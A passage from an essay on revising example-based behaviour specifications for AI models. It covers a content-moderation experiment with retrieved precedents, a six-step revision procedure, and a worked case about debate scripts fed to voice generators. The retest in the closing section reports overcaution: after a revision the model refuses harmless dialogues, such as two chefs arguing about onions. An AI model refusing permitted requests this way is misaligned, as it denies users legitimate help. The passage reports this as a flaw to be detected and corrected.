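For the model in the fourth row, nobody withdrew the old examples. If it had kept giving its old answers, it would have been right on about 65% of the posts whose labels stayed the same, which is 52% of all posts. A few of its old mistakes would also have become correct by luck, for a total of about 54%. Its actual score was 53.8%, so the new policy seems to have had almost no effect on it.

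CaseLaw's lead over the trained methods is less informative. The researchers avoided retraining, but people still had to supply the new labels, for about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 posts if the changes were evenly spread. A model retrained on the same labels might have recovered too. Lu and colleagues, most of whom work for Xiaohongshu, also don't report whether they updated Class-RAG's examples, which its design allows. All four exemptions made the policy more lenient, so the experiment didn't test changes that make a policy stricter.

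Voting also needs far more examples than most developers will write for one exception. CaseLaw's F1 score fell from 83.8 to 64.0 out of 100 when it had 1,000 cases instead of 40,000. It fell to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5 when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates. A developer with fifty examples of invented quotations should let the model reason from them instead of voting, and should avoid adding near-duplicates, such as every complaint about the same joke.

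### A procedure for revisions

For an exception in a behaviour specification, a revision could go as follows:

1. **Log disputed decisions.** Collect refusals that users contest, answers that change when someone rewords the request, requests that divide reviewers, and kinds of request that no example covers. Include a sample of uncontested answers too. Keep the log separate from the examples in use until people have reviewed it. Lu and colleagues admit a batch of logged cases only if moderators agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sample.
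2. **Decide the important ones and give reasons.** Have several people decide alone before they discuss the request. The written reason should also mention what the decision leaves open, because readers may infer the converse. The Supreme Court tried to make a work's unpublished status count against fair use, but Beebe found that judges mostly treated publication as a point in favour.
3. **Mark the older examples that the decision affects.** Search for them by meaning and by keyword, as Lu and colleagues do, and mark each one as kept, narrowed or withdrawn, with the date and any replacement. Adding a new example is not enough. If nine old examples support one answer and two new ones support another, a system that counts votes will still give the old answer.
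4. **Remove withdrawn examples wherever they are in use.** Besides the specification, they may appear in the retrieval library, the grader's instructions, the training data and staff summaries. Editing a library takes effect at once, but a trained model can keep the old habit until the developer trains it again.
5. **Retest earlier cases.** Before running the test, list the answers that should change. Any other change is a side effect, and a person should look at it.
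6. **Publish a dated version.** List the changed decisions with their reasons, and keep old versions available so that people can tell which text applied when the model gave a particular answer.

### How often to revise

Courts have a strong reason to leave precedents alone, because a new reading of fair use can apply to copying that has already happened. A film-maker who relied on the old reading may then owe damages. A new version of a model's specification affects only future answers, so developers should correct mistakes more readily than courts do.

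But after a revision, companies that build products on the model have to test them again, and users who get a new answer to an old request may reasonably think the model is inconsistent. Suppose a revision corrects 500 answers a month but spoils 120 that used to be right, for a net gain of 380, and the retesting does as much harm as 2,000 wrong answers. The revision then takes a little over five months to make up for the retesting. If the developer revises the same example again after three months, the first change will have done more harm than good.

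It seems sensible to fix dangerous permissions immediately and save most other changes for a scheduled release. A developer should be especially careful after a single embarrassing news story, when it is tempting to add a refusal and move on. A new decision isn't ready until someone can state a reason for it that also gives the right answers to earlier cases.

### One changed decision

Suppose the log for invented quotations shows that teachers have started feeding the script of the rent control debate into voice generators that imitate the two party leaders. Under the decided example, the model labels each speaker as a student playing a part, but the voice generators read only the speeches, so the class hears what sounds like a recording of a real debate.

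Five reviewers consider a request for such a script. Three would write it with the usual labels and two would change it. After discussion they agree that the labels were meant to keep an excerpt recognisable as an exercise, and that they no longer do. The model should still write the debate, but each speech should begin with words such as "I'm playing the opposition leader".

The reviewers could narrow the old example to scripts for reading and add a second example for audio. But a teacher who plans to use a voice generator may not mention it, so the model often couldn't tell which example applied. The new format works for both, at the price of a slightly clumsier script. They therefore withdraw the old example completely:

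> The first version of the rent control debate was withdrawn on 12 January 2027 because software drops the speaker labels when it reads the script aloud. In the second version, which replaces it, each speech begins with a statement that a student is playing the part.

A search for related examples finds the debate in which one leader falsely admits to doing landlords a favour. The model should still leave out the admission, so the example's answer stands, but its script needs the new opening words. The closed list for education also needs to require those words, because it currently requires only that the script give each line to a student. The journalism tutor's mock report can stay as it is because its warning is already inside the quotation marks.

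The developer then retests 200 earlier requests, expecting the answers to 14 debate requests to change, but 23 answers change. The other nine are refusals of harmless dialogues, including the two chefs arguing in French about onions, apparently because the model has learned to treat reading aloud as a reason to refuse. The developer adds a permission for the chefs' dialogue, which the learner will read in her own voice, and reruns the test. This time only the answers to the 14 debate requests change.

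Of 300 new debate scripts checked after the release, 21 use the old format. All 21 come from one education company, which had copied the first version of the example into its instructions to the model.
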